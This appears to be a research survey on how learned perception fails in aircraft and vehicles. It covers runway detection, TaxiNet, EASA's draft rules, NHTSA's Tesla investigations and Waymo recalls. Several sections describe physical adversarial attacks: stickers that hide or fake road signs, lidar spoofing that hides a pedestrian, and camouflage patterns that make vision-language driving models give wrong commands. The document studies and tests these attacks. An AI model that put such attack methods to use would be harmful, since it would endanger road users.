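At night, a runway appears mainly as a pattern of lights, and the detector trained only on daytime pictures lost three-quarters of its score. Adding simulated night pictures to the training data nearly tripled the score on the same real photographs, so most of the original drop came from distribution shift, meaning that night scenes were unlike the training pictures. A shortage of light accounts for at most the remaining gap of about 24 points between day and night. No detector had trained on real night pictures, and doing so might narrow the gap further.

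X-Plane pictures worked much better here than in LARD 2.0. The detector did about as well by day when trained only on X-Plane pictures as when trained on real ones. Chigot and colleagues suggest that earlier training on ordinary photographs helped. Their real training set was also small and repetitive, which made its results easier to match.

The scores don't measure how often an aircraft would have landed safely. The labels were generated automatically from the aircraft's satellite position. Poor calibration or a cloud in front of the runway can make a label wrong, and a detector then loses points for a correct answer. The 200 pictures come from eight airports, and many show the same runway from nearby points, so they amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests.

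*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, 2025) describes software that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The software then checks whether the measurements agree with one another and rejects those that appear faulty, using a method adapted from satellite navigation. This can leave the system with no position instead of a wrong one, and a crew or another instrument can handle a missing position more easily.

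### Steering along a centreline

TaxiNet, the best-known test case on the ground, is a neural network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. It uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the line and how far its heading is off. Boeing supplied the version in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) and required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the line. In some tests the aircraft started up to 8 metres away and had ten seconds to get within that distance.

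The TaxiNet tests described here were all done in simulation, but they are closed-loop tests, so they show how errors in reading images build up into position errors. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a search for starting positions from which the aircraft would leave the runway. Some failures occurred because the camera was on the right wing, which gave it a wider view of the runway from one side of the centre line than from the other. Another was caused by a runway marking. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch in the simulated image, the aircraft completed the same run safely. The network had misread a clear image, with no noise, bad weather or camera fault.

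*SAVER* (2024) adds random noise to every pixel. The simulated aircraft, a Cessna 208B, started 5 metres from the centreline, pointing 10 degrees off, and taxied at 5 metres a second. It had 20 seconds to get within 1 metre of the line, and its likelihood of doing so was below 90%. Random noise did not stop the Passat in the tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. The Passat only had to stay on the road and avoid parked cars, while the aircraft had to meet a tolerance of 1 metre. TaxiNet also works from a reduced image, which has fewer pixels over which errors can cancel.

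### European rules for learned perception in aircraft

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, responded to the European Union's AI Act by drafting specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It published them in November 2025 as a proposal for consultation, so they were not binding at that stage. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data. It applies to Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them. These levels are unrelated to the SAE levels for cars.

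The proposal sets out a general framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply that framework to the rules for particular fields of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the document that started this work, bases it on the agency's earlier guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2.

Much depends on how precisely the makers of a camera-based landing system define the conditions in which it may operate. Bougacha and colleagues do this for the geometry of an approach. The aircraft must be between 280 metres and 6 kilometres from the start of the runway, no more than 3 degrees to either side, and within set limits for pitch, roll and heading. Their detector found 56% of the runways that lay slightly outside those limits. A second detector, whose training included such cases, found 95%, but its average precision within the limits was lower (87.0% against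 96.7%) because the test counted its extra detections as false alarms. Rain, haze and fading light are much harder to define than angles and distances, and the real night photographs show how much a detector's accuracy can depend on them.

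## Experiments with deliberate interference

A noise test uses disturbances that nobody has tailored to the model and measures how often the model makes mistakes. In an attack experiment, researchers search for a disturbance that causes a mistake, usually with software that improves a pattern step by step. Finding one proves the mistake is possible, but does not show how often dirt, wear or bad light would cause it by chance. A success rate of 85% means the model erred in 85% of the pictures that contained the attacker's pattern. Estimating the danger on a road would also require knowing how many people try such attacks and how many of the resulting errors cause harm.

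The results also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access, so they usually develop the pattern on another model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target, an effect called transfer. Since carmakers keep their models secret, success in a black-box test is better evidence of a practical threat than success in a white-box test.

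### From image files to road signs

The first attacks altered image files directly. A real camera's noise masks changes smaller than one grey level. An attacker on the road also cannot alter the background, and printers do not reproduce every colour exactly.

Researchers disagreed early on about whether such attacks would work outside a computer. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some did, but Lu and colleagues reported in 2017 that the effect was hard to achieve when the view changed realistically. Other groups soon produced patterns that worked despite such changes.

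In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tried to make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They had trained the classifier on American road signs and had full access to it. They searched for a pattern that would fool the classifier across many photographs of a sign from different distances and angles, and put it on a real stop sign as black and white stickers resembling graffiti.

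The stickers worked from all 15 camera positions tested, between 1.5 and 12 metres from the sign. Some of these successes were narrow, and at one position the classifier gave the false label a confidence of 37% and the correct one 31%. The team then filmed the sign with a phone on a moving car, starting about 76 metres away and driving at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). The classifier labelled the sign with the false speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Against a second classifier, the stickers worked from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the frames from the moving car.

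These tests covered only the labelling of signs. Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, whereas a car's software has to find the sign first. When they cropped the pictures less precisely, the stickers produced the intended false label in 70% of cases for the first classifier and 60% for the second. They did not test any vehicle's own recognition system.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions. This result does not show how many other cars have the same weakness.

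### Stop signs and speed limits in production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested several published attacks on four production car models. The cars were 2023 or 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both.

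The attacks were meant to hide a sign from the car. Wang and colleagues chose three that had already worked on academic models other than those they were designed against, including a later version of the attack by Eykholt's group. They had to rebuild all three because nobody had released the code. Their versions succeeded in 60.5% to 98.7% of cases against the same kind of target as the originals, which was about as often as the originals or more often, so poor copying is unlikely to explain failures on the cars.

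The researchers developed each attack on two surrogate models and printed it as stickers. They used five combinations of car and sign type, for a total of 30 tests of three runs each. The cars approached the signs at 5 mph (8 km/h) from about 50 metres away, on a car-park roof in bright sunshine. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when its driver needed it.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed in every run. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, succeeded in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The attack with the best published transfer rate (89.8%) failed on all four cars, while one with a published rate of 18.9% succeeded against one car in all three attempts. Transfer rates between academic models were evidently a poor guide to which attack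 would work on a given car.

The 6.7% is an average over attacks, but a determined attacker would not choose one at random. Someone with access to the vulnerable model could try all six stop-sign patterns and keep one of the two that worked. The attacks defeated one of the five sign-recognition functions, if one working pattern is enough to count as a defeat. Three failed runs are also too few to prove that a pattern never works.

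Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all the sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. They named five possible models to conceal which four they tested.

### Memory for signs

To investigate why most attacks failed, Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary tracking software discards an object within about three seconds.

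Memory makes it harder to hide a sign from a car, because the attack fails if the car recognises the sign even once during the approach. It also makes it easier to fool the car with a fake sign, which the car only has to accept once.

Suppose the approach contains m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack has a chance x of working in each one. If the stretches are independent,

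chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of making a fake sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With five stretches and a 50% chance of success in each, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and makes a fake one appear 97% of the time. A test that only averages over frames would score both attacks at 50%.

Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas to recalculate the success of the three hiding attacks on academic models. The stickers were photographed outdoors from up to 30 metres away.

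| Hiding attack | Attacker's knowledge | Sign hidden, average over distances | Sign hidden for the whole approach (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group, 2018 | Full | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| | Surrogate only | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Second attack, 2019 | Full | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| | Surrogate only | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Third attack, 2022 | Full | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| | Surrogate only | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The 2018 attack had a higher average success rate when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, but it was less likely to hide the sign for the whole approach. It worked almost every time beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would have recognised the sign.

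The 2019 paper also describes an attack that makes fake signs appear. Its calculated success rate was 87.6% when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and 64.2% when the attacker had only a surrogate model. This suggests that fake signs are the greater danger for cars with memory, and a false stop sign or speed limit could cause sudden braking or speeding. But Wang and colleagues tested only hidden signs on the production cars, so the higher risk from fake signs is based only on calculation.

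The calculation also treats the stretches as independent, although the same model processes images of the same sticker in all of them. If an attack that succeeds in one stretch is more likely to succeed in the next, hiding a sign is easier than the formula predicts and faking one is harder.

Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on production cars. The one car without a memory for stop signs resisted all six stop-sign patterns, while the car that two patterns fooled did have one. The recognition model in the car without memory may have been less like the surrogates. Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.7% also comes from the change of measure, because the original papers averaged over frames and Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches. In their recalculation, this change alone reduced the average transfer rate from 39.1% to 12.6%.

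### False and missing lidar points

An attacker who shines light into a lidar can create false echoes, which become points where there is no object (an injection attack), or drown out the echoes from a real object (a removal attack). Both attacks change the sensor's measurement, whereas a sticker changes the object and leaves the camera working normally.

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), replaying false lidar points without regard to the detection model never made Baidu's Apollo driving software detect an obstacle. A real car returned many more points than the attack produced, and over a wider angle. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the model and aims to make a false vehicle appear 5 to 8 metres ahead. In a driving simulator, a false vehicle that close made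 the car brake hard. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes a way to hide real objects from the detection software, also without knowledge of that software.

Newer lidars have features that prevent sensors from interfering with one another. Some randomize the timing of their pulses, and some give the pulses a pattern, or fingerprint, that the sensor checks when the light returns. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of lidar attacks, notes that these features make it harder to inject a chosen shape.

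Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested attacks on newer lidars at road speed. They presented the work at the same 2025 symposium as Wang and colleagues, and two researchers took part in both studies. In earlier removal and injection experiments, vehicles approached at no more than 5 km/h and the attacker was at most 15 metres away. In the new tests, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar at up to 60 km/h along a private road, while a roadside device aimed at the sensor from up to 110 metres away. The attack was meant to hide a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane.

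The experiments used two newer lidars, each with its own detection software. The attack on the first required no knowledge of its scanning pattern. The second had pulse fingerprinting, and the attacker needed some knowledge of its scan timing. The table gives the results of four runs per lidar at 60 km/h, along with the share of frames in which the software missed the pedestrian without an attack.

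| Distance to pedestrian | First lidar, missed without attack | First lidar, attack success | Fingerprinting lidar, missed without attack | Fingerprinting lidar, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
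| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The attack on the first lidar made the software miss the pedestrian in nearly all frames between 10 and 40 metres, a range in which it had previously found them in every frame. Higher speed did not reduce the success rate. The attack had to remove about 95% of the pedestrian's points to hide the pedestrian reliably.

The evidence for the fingerprinting lidar is strong only at longer distances. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, and within 10 metres, it missed them less often under attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline at short range to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light.

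An attack that hides a pedestrian only at long range can still be dangerous. Sato and colleagues compare their results with a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, which leaves out reaction time. The formula that Vassilev and colleagues use gives a stopping distance of about 36 metres at that speed, assuming a one-second reaction time and a dry road. If an attack hides the pedestrian until the car is 40 metres away, the car can stop with only about 4 metres to spare.

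In these high-speed runs, the detection software did not control the car. Sato and colleagues tested a complete self-driving vehicle only at low speed, using the open-source driving software Autoware and an older lidar with a predictable scan. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under a removal attack, it drove into the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. In another test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

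The vehicle found obstacles by grouping lidar points, so the test does not show whether a camera or radar would have prevented the collision. Sato and colleagues accept that adding other kinds of sensor could reduce the danger, but argue that this is far from a sufficient defence, partly because researchers have found attacks on cameras and radars too. An attacker would still have to fool the different sensors about the same object at the same moment, which is harder than fooling one.

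Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. They stress that an error in one component causes harm only if it survives later processing. Later processing can also make an attack more dangerous. For example, creating a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar remains difficult, so an attacker may be unable to trigger an emergency stop directly. But a false vehicle farther away might still trigger one if it appears to move and the prediction software expects it to cross the car's path.

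More recent work has extended the range of methods. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes attacks that use mirrors to mislead a lidar, tested on one family of sensors in dry weather and at low speed. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) targets the vehicle's estimate of its own position rather than its detection of objects. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that existing protections against jamming do not prevent missed pedestrians, because the jammed points are close to random and no longer contain the shape of the scene. Sato and colleagues think software could easily recognise this random pattern, but a car that detected the jamming might still be unable to detect what was on the road ahead.

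### Attacks on vision-language driving models

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that older physical attacks transfer poorly to vision-language driving models because they were designed to disrupt object detection. Its camouflage pattern caused several models to give wrong driving commands from varied viewpoints, and scored 30% better than earlier attacks on the paper's own measure. A wrong command can lead to a crash more directly than a wrong label can, but the car may still have time to correct it.

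*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares how several open-source, camera-only driving models respond to an attacker who has no access to their internals. It uses closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, which can show whether a wrong command leads to a crash. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses whether an attack pattern made for one of these models also works on another.

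The production-car tests are a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from transfer rates between open models, whether high or low. Vision-language models may also give attackers more knowledge of the system they target. If a manufacturer builds its system on a freely downloadable model, the attacker starts with close to white-box access.

### The dispute over practical importance

Security researchers study the worst case because an attacker will look for it, so a pattern that would never occur by chance still matters if someone can print it. Eykholt and colleagues defended white-box tests by arguing that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering. Wang and colleagues disagree, saying that no generally effective way to do this exists for commercial sign recognition. If Wang and colleagues are right, white-box success rates are higher than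 most attackers could achieve today, but the tests still reveal weaknesses that a manufacturer could fix.

A common objection is that stealing a stop sign or throwing a rock would be easier than attacking a lidar. Sato and colleagues answer that a lidar attack targets the technology itself, so it could appeal to someone who wants to damage the reputation of self-driving services. They concede that their equipment is expensive and that robotaxi companies may have protections the researchers don't know about. Their argument about reputation is stronger for attacks that cause a crash than for those that only make a car stop, because a person can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it.

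The objection is weaker for stickers, which are cheap. Drivers notice a missing stop sign and report it, but a sign with what looks like graffiti on it can stay in place for months because people can still read it.

Crash records can do little to settle the dispute. An investigator could find a sticker on a sign, but light aimed at a lidar leaves no mark on the road, and the only evidence may be in sensor data that the car did not keep. A lack of crashes traced to attacks could therefore mean that nobody has attempted one, that attempts have failed, or that investigators have not recognised successful ones.

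Attacks can also affect more vehicles than most accidental faults. A dirty lens affects one car, but a pattern that reliably fools one car is likely to fool others with the same camera and software. Wang and colleagues found a limit to this risk, since neither successful pattern worked on a second model. However, both patterns worked every time on the vulnerable model, and the researchers reported this to its manufacturer before publishing.

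## Records of cars and robotaxis in public use

Cars on public roads encounter glare, fog and roadworks that researchers don't control, and they run commercial software that outsiders can rarely test. American regulators learn of failures mainly from owners' complaints, recall notices, and the crash reports that manufacturers must file under a rule called the Standing General Order. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects these records to find defects, but the records often do not show whether the sensor, the perception software or the planning software was responsible.

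### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it even while it steers and brakes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began replacing its mix of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. It also introduced degradation detection, software that warns the driver when it detects that the cameras' view is too poor.

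NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's "self-driving" feature, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crash reports. In March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the upgrade means that NHTSA has found enough evidence to suggest a real and significant problem. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and includes newer models.

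NHTSA has counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. Any camera performs badly in strong glare or thick dust. NHTSA alleges that Tesla's software is defective because it failed to detect the loss of visibility, or detected it too late to warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system alerted the driver immediately before impact or not at all. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 30 metres a second travels 45 metres before braking.

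Tesla's responses to NHTSA revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of them, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The system therefore missed the vehicle and also failed to detect that its cameras could not see well enough to find one. The driver is meant to notice a missed vehicle, but a driver who trusts the system and gets no warning may not be watching closely enough.

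The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it under the Standing General Order seven months later. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This may mean only that the drivers would have been warned earlier, which would have helped only if they had responded in time.

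In the document that opened the engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA says it is concerned that the system fails to detect poor visibility or warn properly, both in its original form and after the update. It lists six more recent incidents that may be related. At that point, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

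Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The defect itself could also make such crashes harder to find, because a car that failed to detect fog may not have logged it.

Tesla said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates glare. Software that works from less processed pixel values might well keep differences that ordinary image processing discards. But if sunlight fills a pixel to capacity, its value is the same whatever lies behind the glare. The benefit therefore depends on how many pixels still hold usable values when the sun is in view.

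### NHTSA's questions to Tesla

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and hand over control. NHTSA could use both sets of figures to check whether the driver has enough time to stop.

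NHTSA also requests data on two versions of the warning software, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, it asks for the numbers of correct warnings, false alarms and misses, the threshold for a warning, and the number of training examples that contain fog, glare or dust. A shortage of such examples would suggest that distribution shift is a cause of errors, which Tesla could reduce with more training data.

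A correct detection helps little if the driver overlooks the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the changes affected drivers.

NHTSA also asked about 15 public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over in fog. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. It is not clear from the title whether the document describes test results, an argument within the company or something else.

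The investigation defines poor visibility narrowly, as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA notes that wipers can deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness, so a crash on a rainy night might not count. Yet rainy nights greatly shortened detection distances in the track tests by Jiang and colleagues.

NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The public may learn little from the answers. Land Line reported after the March upgrade that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

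### Unexpected braking

An older investigation concerns the opposite error, in which Teslas braked for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) reports that the investigation began with 354 complaints and covered an estimated 416,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The investigation later grew to cover 695,000 cars.

NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas without requiring any action from the company, according to the agency's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), dated 29 June. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA announced the decision on 2 July, the day it sent Tesla the questions about visibility. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900 incidents, about one for every 27 cars, and no collisions.

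Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph at motorway speeds within one to three seconds. That range runs from gentle braking at about 1.5 metres per second squared (10 mph lost over three seconds) to about as hard as a car can brake on dry asphalt (20 mph lost in one second).

If a Tesla loses 20 mph, or about 9 metres a second, and the driver behind brakes in exactly the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by about 13 metres. A driver who had left two seconds' distance at 30 metres a second would still have about 47 of the original 60 metres, but one following 15 metres behind would have only about 2 metres left. Tesla drivers also limited the danger, typically by pressing the accelerator to override the braking.

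Many complaints described sunny days with shadows on the road, and some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Both patterns are consistent with software mistaking shadows for obstacles, although NHTSA does not name a cause. Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the problem, and reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

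The fall in complaints probably reflects a real improvement, but complaints also depend on publicity. NHTSA found that they had coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Some owners may have stopped reporting a fault they had learned to override. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

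NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no consumer complaints for the visibility investigation, while its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 for the braking investigation.

| | Poor visibility | Unexpected braking |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Misses without a timely warning | Braking with nothing ahead |
| Vehicles covered | About 3.2 million | 695,000 |
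| Consumer complaints to NHTSA | 0 | 1,182 |
| Crashes | 9 | 0 |
| Deaths | 1 | 0 |

The contrast arises partly because crash reports prompted one case and complaints the other. False alarms are also easier to notice. Everyone in the car feels a sudden false alarm, but a failure to detect a vehicle goes unnoticed until the driver sees the danger or the car hits something. A regulator that relied on complaints would therefore hear about false alarms much sooner than about misses.

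The two cases may be connected, because a stricter threshold for braking can reduce false alarms but increase misses. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla about every change it had made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and about any effect of those changes on misses. Tesla's figures could show whether the changes reduced false braking but increased misses.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

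Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, and have no driver to correct an error. A software recall does not necessarily take them off the road. Waymo describes such a recall as notice that it intends to fix a problem, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

The clearest case of a robotaxi detecting a hazard but responding wrongly occurred in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. An empty Waymo robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow for such water without stopping on roads with higher speed limits, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

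The car's sensors had detected the water ahead. Depth is harder to measure, because a camera mainly captures the surface of muddy water. The planning software therefore had to act without being certain of the depth, and it was set to cross slowly even though the road might have been impassable. A more cautious rule would have stopped the car with the same sensors, but it might also have stopped the car at harmless puddles.

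On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with a higher risk of flooding. This first remedy did not change how the cars recognise water, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. Transport Topics reports that Waymo was also refining its operations during intense rain.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles and 13 events in construction zones. In Phoenix, six robotaxis did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove into freeway construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the Bay Area vehicles failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

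In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger on one May trip said that the car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance. His account shows that a person could see the warnings, but not whether the software missed them or detected them and kept going.

Twelve of the 13 events took place on two days, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. They are strong evidence that a single unfamiliar layout can cause several cars in a row to fail. Because robotaxis that share software can all make the same mistake at the same roadworks, the 13 events are much weaker evidence about the overall failure rate than 13 independent ones would be.

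Waymo's June update addressed both possible causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June.

Closed lanes were still a problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. In another event, a robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

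The June update evidently did not solve the whole problem, but the counts do not show whether it helped. Eleven incidents in 40 days could be better or worse than 13 in the spring, depending on how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closed lanes they encountered.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one over closed lanes and one over police directing traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each appears to cover the entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The second followed a collision on 8 May, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes in most detail. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the robotaxi moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

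Here the car had detected the officer and recognized the signal, but it stopped following the instruction once the officer was out of sight. The remedy is to store the instruction, as Wang and colleagues found production cars do with traffic signs, rather than to sharpen the picture. A hand signal is harder to store than a sign because it stays valid only until the officer gives another, which may happen while the officer is hidden.

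| Recall | Events described | What the car detected |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | 1 | Water that might be impassable |
| Construction zones | 13 | No ramp-closure signs in Phoenix; unclear in the Bay Area |
| Closed freeway lanes | 11 | Unclear |
| Police hand signals | 1 collision | The officer, until traffic blocked the view |

An earlier recall also appears to have had a cause other than faulty sensors. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo states that its sensors remained fully functional while its cars drove past stopped school buses. Waymo updated its software late in 2025, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles.

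Waymo did not attribute the problem to random noise or a broken sensor in any of these recalls. This suggests that better sensors alone would not prevent many of the mistakes that Waymo has had to correct. Sensor noise could still be harmful, because recalls cover only patterns that a company has recognised and can define. Missing a pedestrian once in a dark, noisy image might never lead to a recall. Waymo also left the recall form's field for the cause of the defect blank in the flood, construction-zone and school-bus reports.

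### Waymo's crash rates

A list of failures cannot show whether robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, who also enter floods and ignore closed lanes. In its own comparison, Waymo claimed 92% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes at the time of the construction-zone recall, according to Engadget. By late November, Rivers was citing a claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a serious crash, so the higher one does not necessarily mean that the cars became safer.

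A percentage based on rare events is uncertain, so it should be reported with the mileage and the number of crashes. If each of the 4,488 vehicles drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 164 million miles in a year. Suppose also that human drivers on the same roads have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles and one fatal crash every 100 million. These are round numbers for illustration, although the fatal crash rate is close to the American average.

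| In 164 million miles | Serious-injury crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected with human drivers | 33 | 1.6 |
| Expected with a rate 92% lower | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| A likely count for the robotaxis | 3 | 0 |
| Robotaxi rate as a share of the human rate, 95% confidence interval | 2% to 27% | 0% to 225% |

Three serious crashes instead of the expected 33 would be convincing, since even the upper end of the interval is a 73% reduction. Having no fatal crashes instead of the expected 1.6 would prove very little, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in five chance of a year without one. The result would also be compatible with a fatal crash rate more than twice that of human drivers.

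The fleet would need to drive about 370 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the upper end of the interval down to the human rate, or about 560 million miles with one fatal crash. Measuring the fatal rate as precisely as the serious-injury rate would take 20 times the mileage, or about 3.3 billion miles, because fatal crashes are one-twentieth as common in this example. A fleet of this size would need 20 years to drive that far at 100 miles per vehicle per day, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then.

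A large reduction in injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but does not guarantee one. If robotaxis avoid ordinary collisions at junctions but occasionally make an unusual error at freeway speed, their injury rate could fall much further than their death rate. The construction-zone events are worrying for this reason, even though they hurt few or no people.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers it includes, since a fair benchmark needs similar roads, times of day and weather. Waymo says its human benchmarks are statistically comparable, but it chooses the method and publishes the result, and NHTSA does not require companies to have their public safety statistics independently verified. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object to this in a letter published by Markey's office (2026), citing David Zipper's Bloomberg article *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are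 Safer Than Human Drivers*.

### Tesla's comparison with human drivers

The senators mainly criticize Tesla, whose representatives have claimed that FSD is ten times safer than human driving or has 85% fewer crashes. Citing a Reuters investigation, the senators argue that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with human crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a much broader category.

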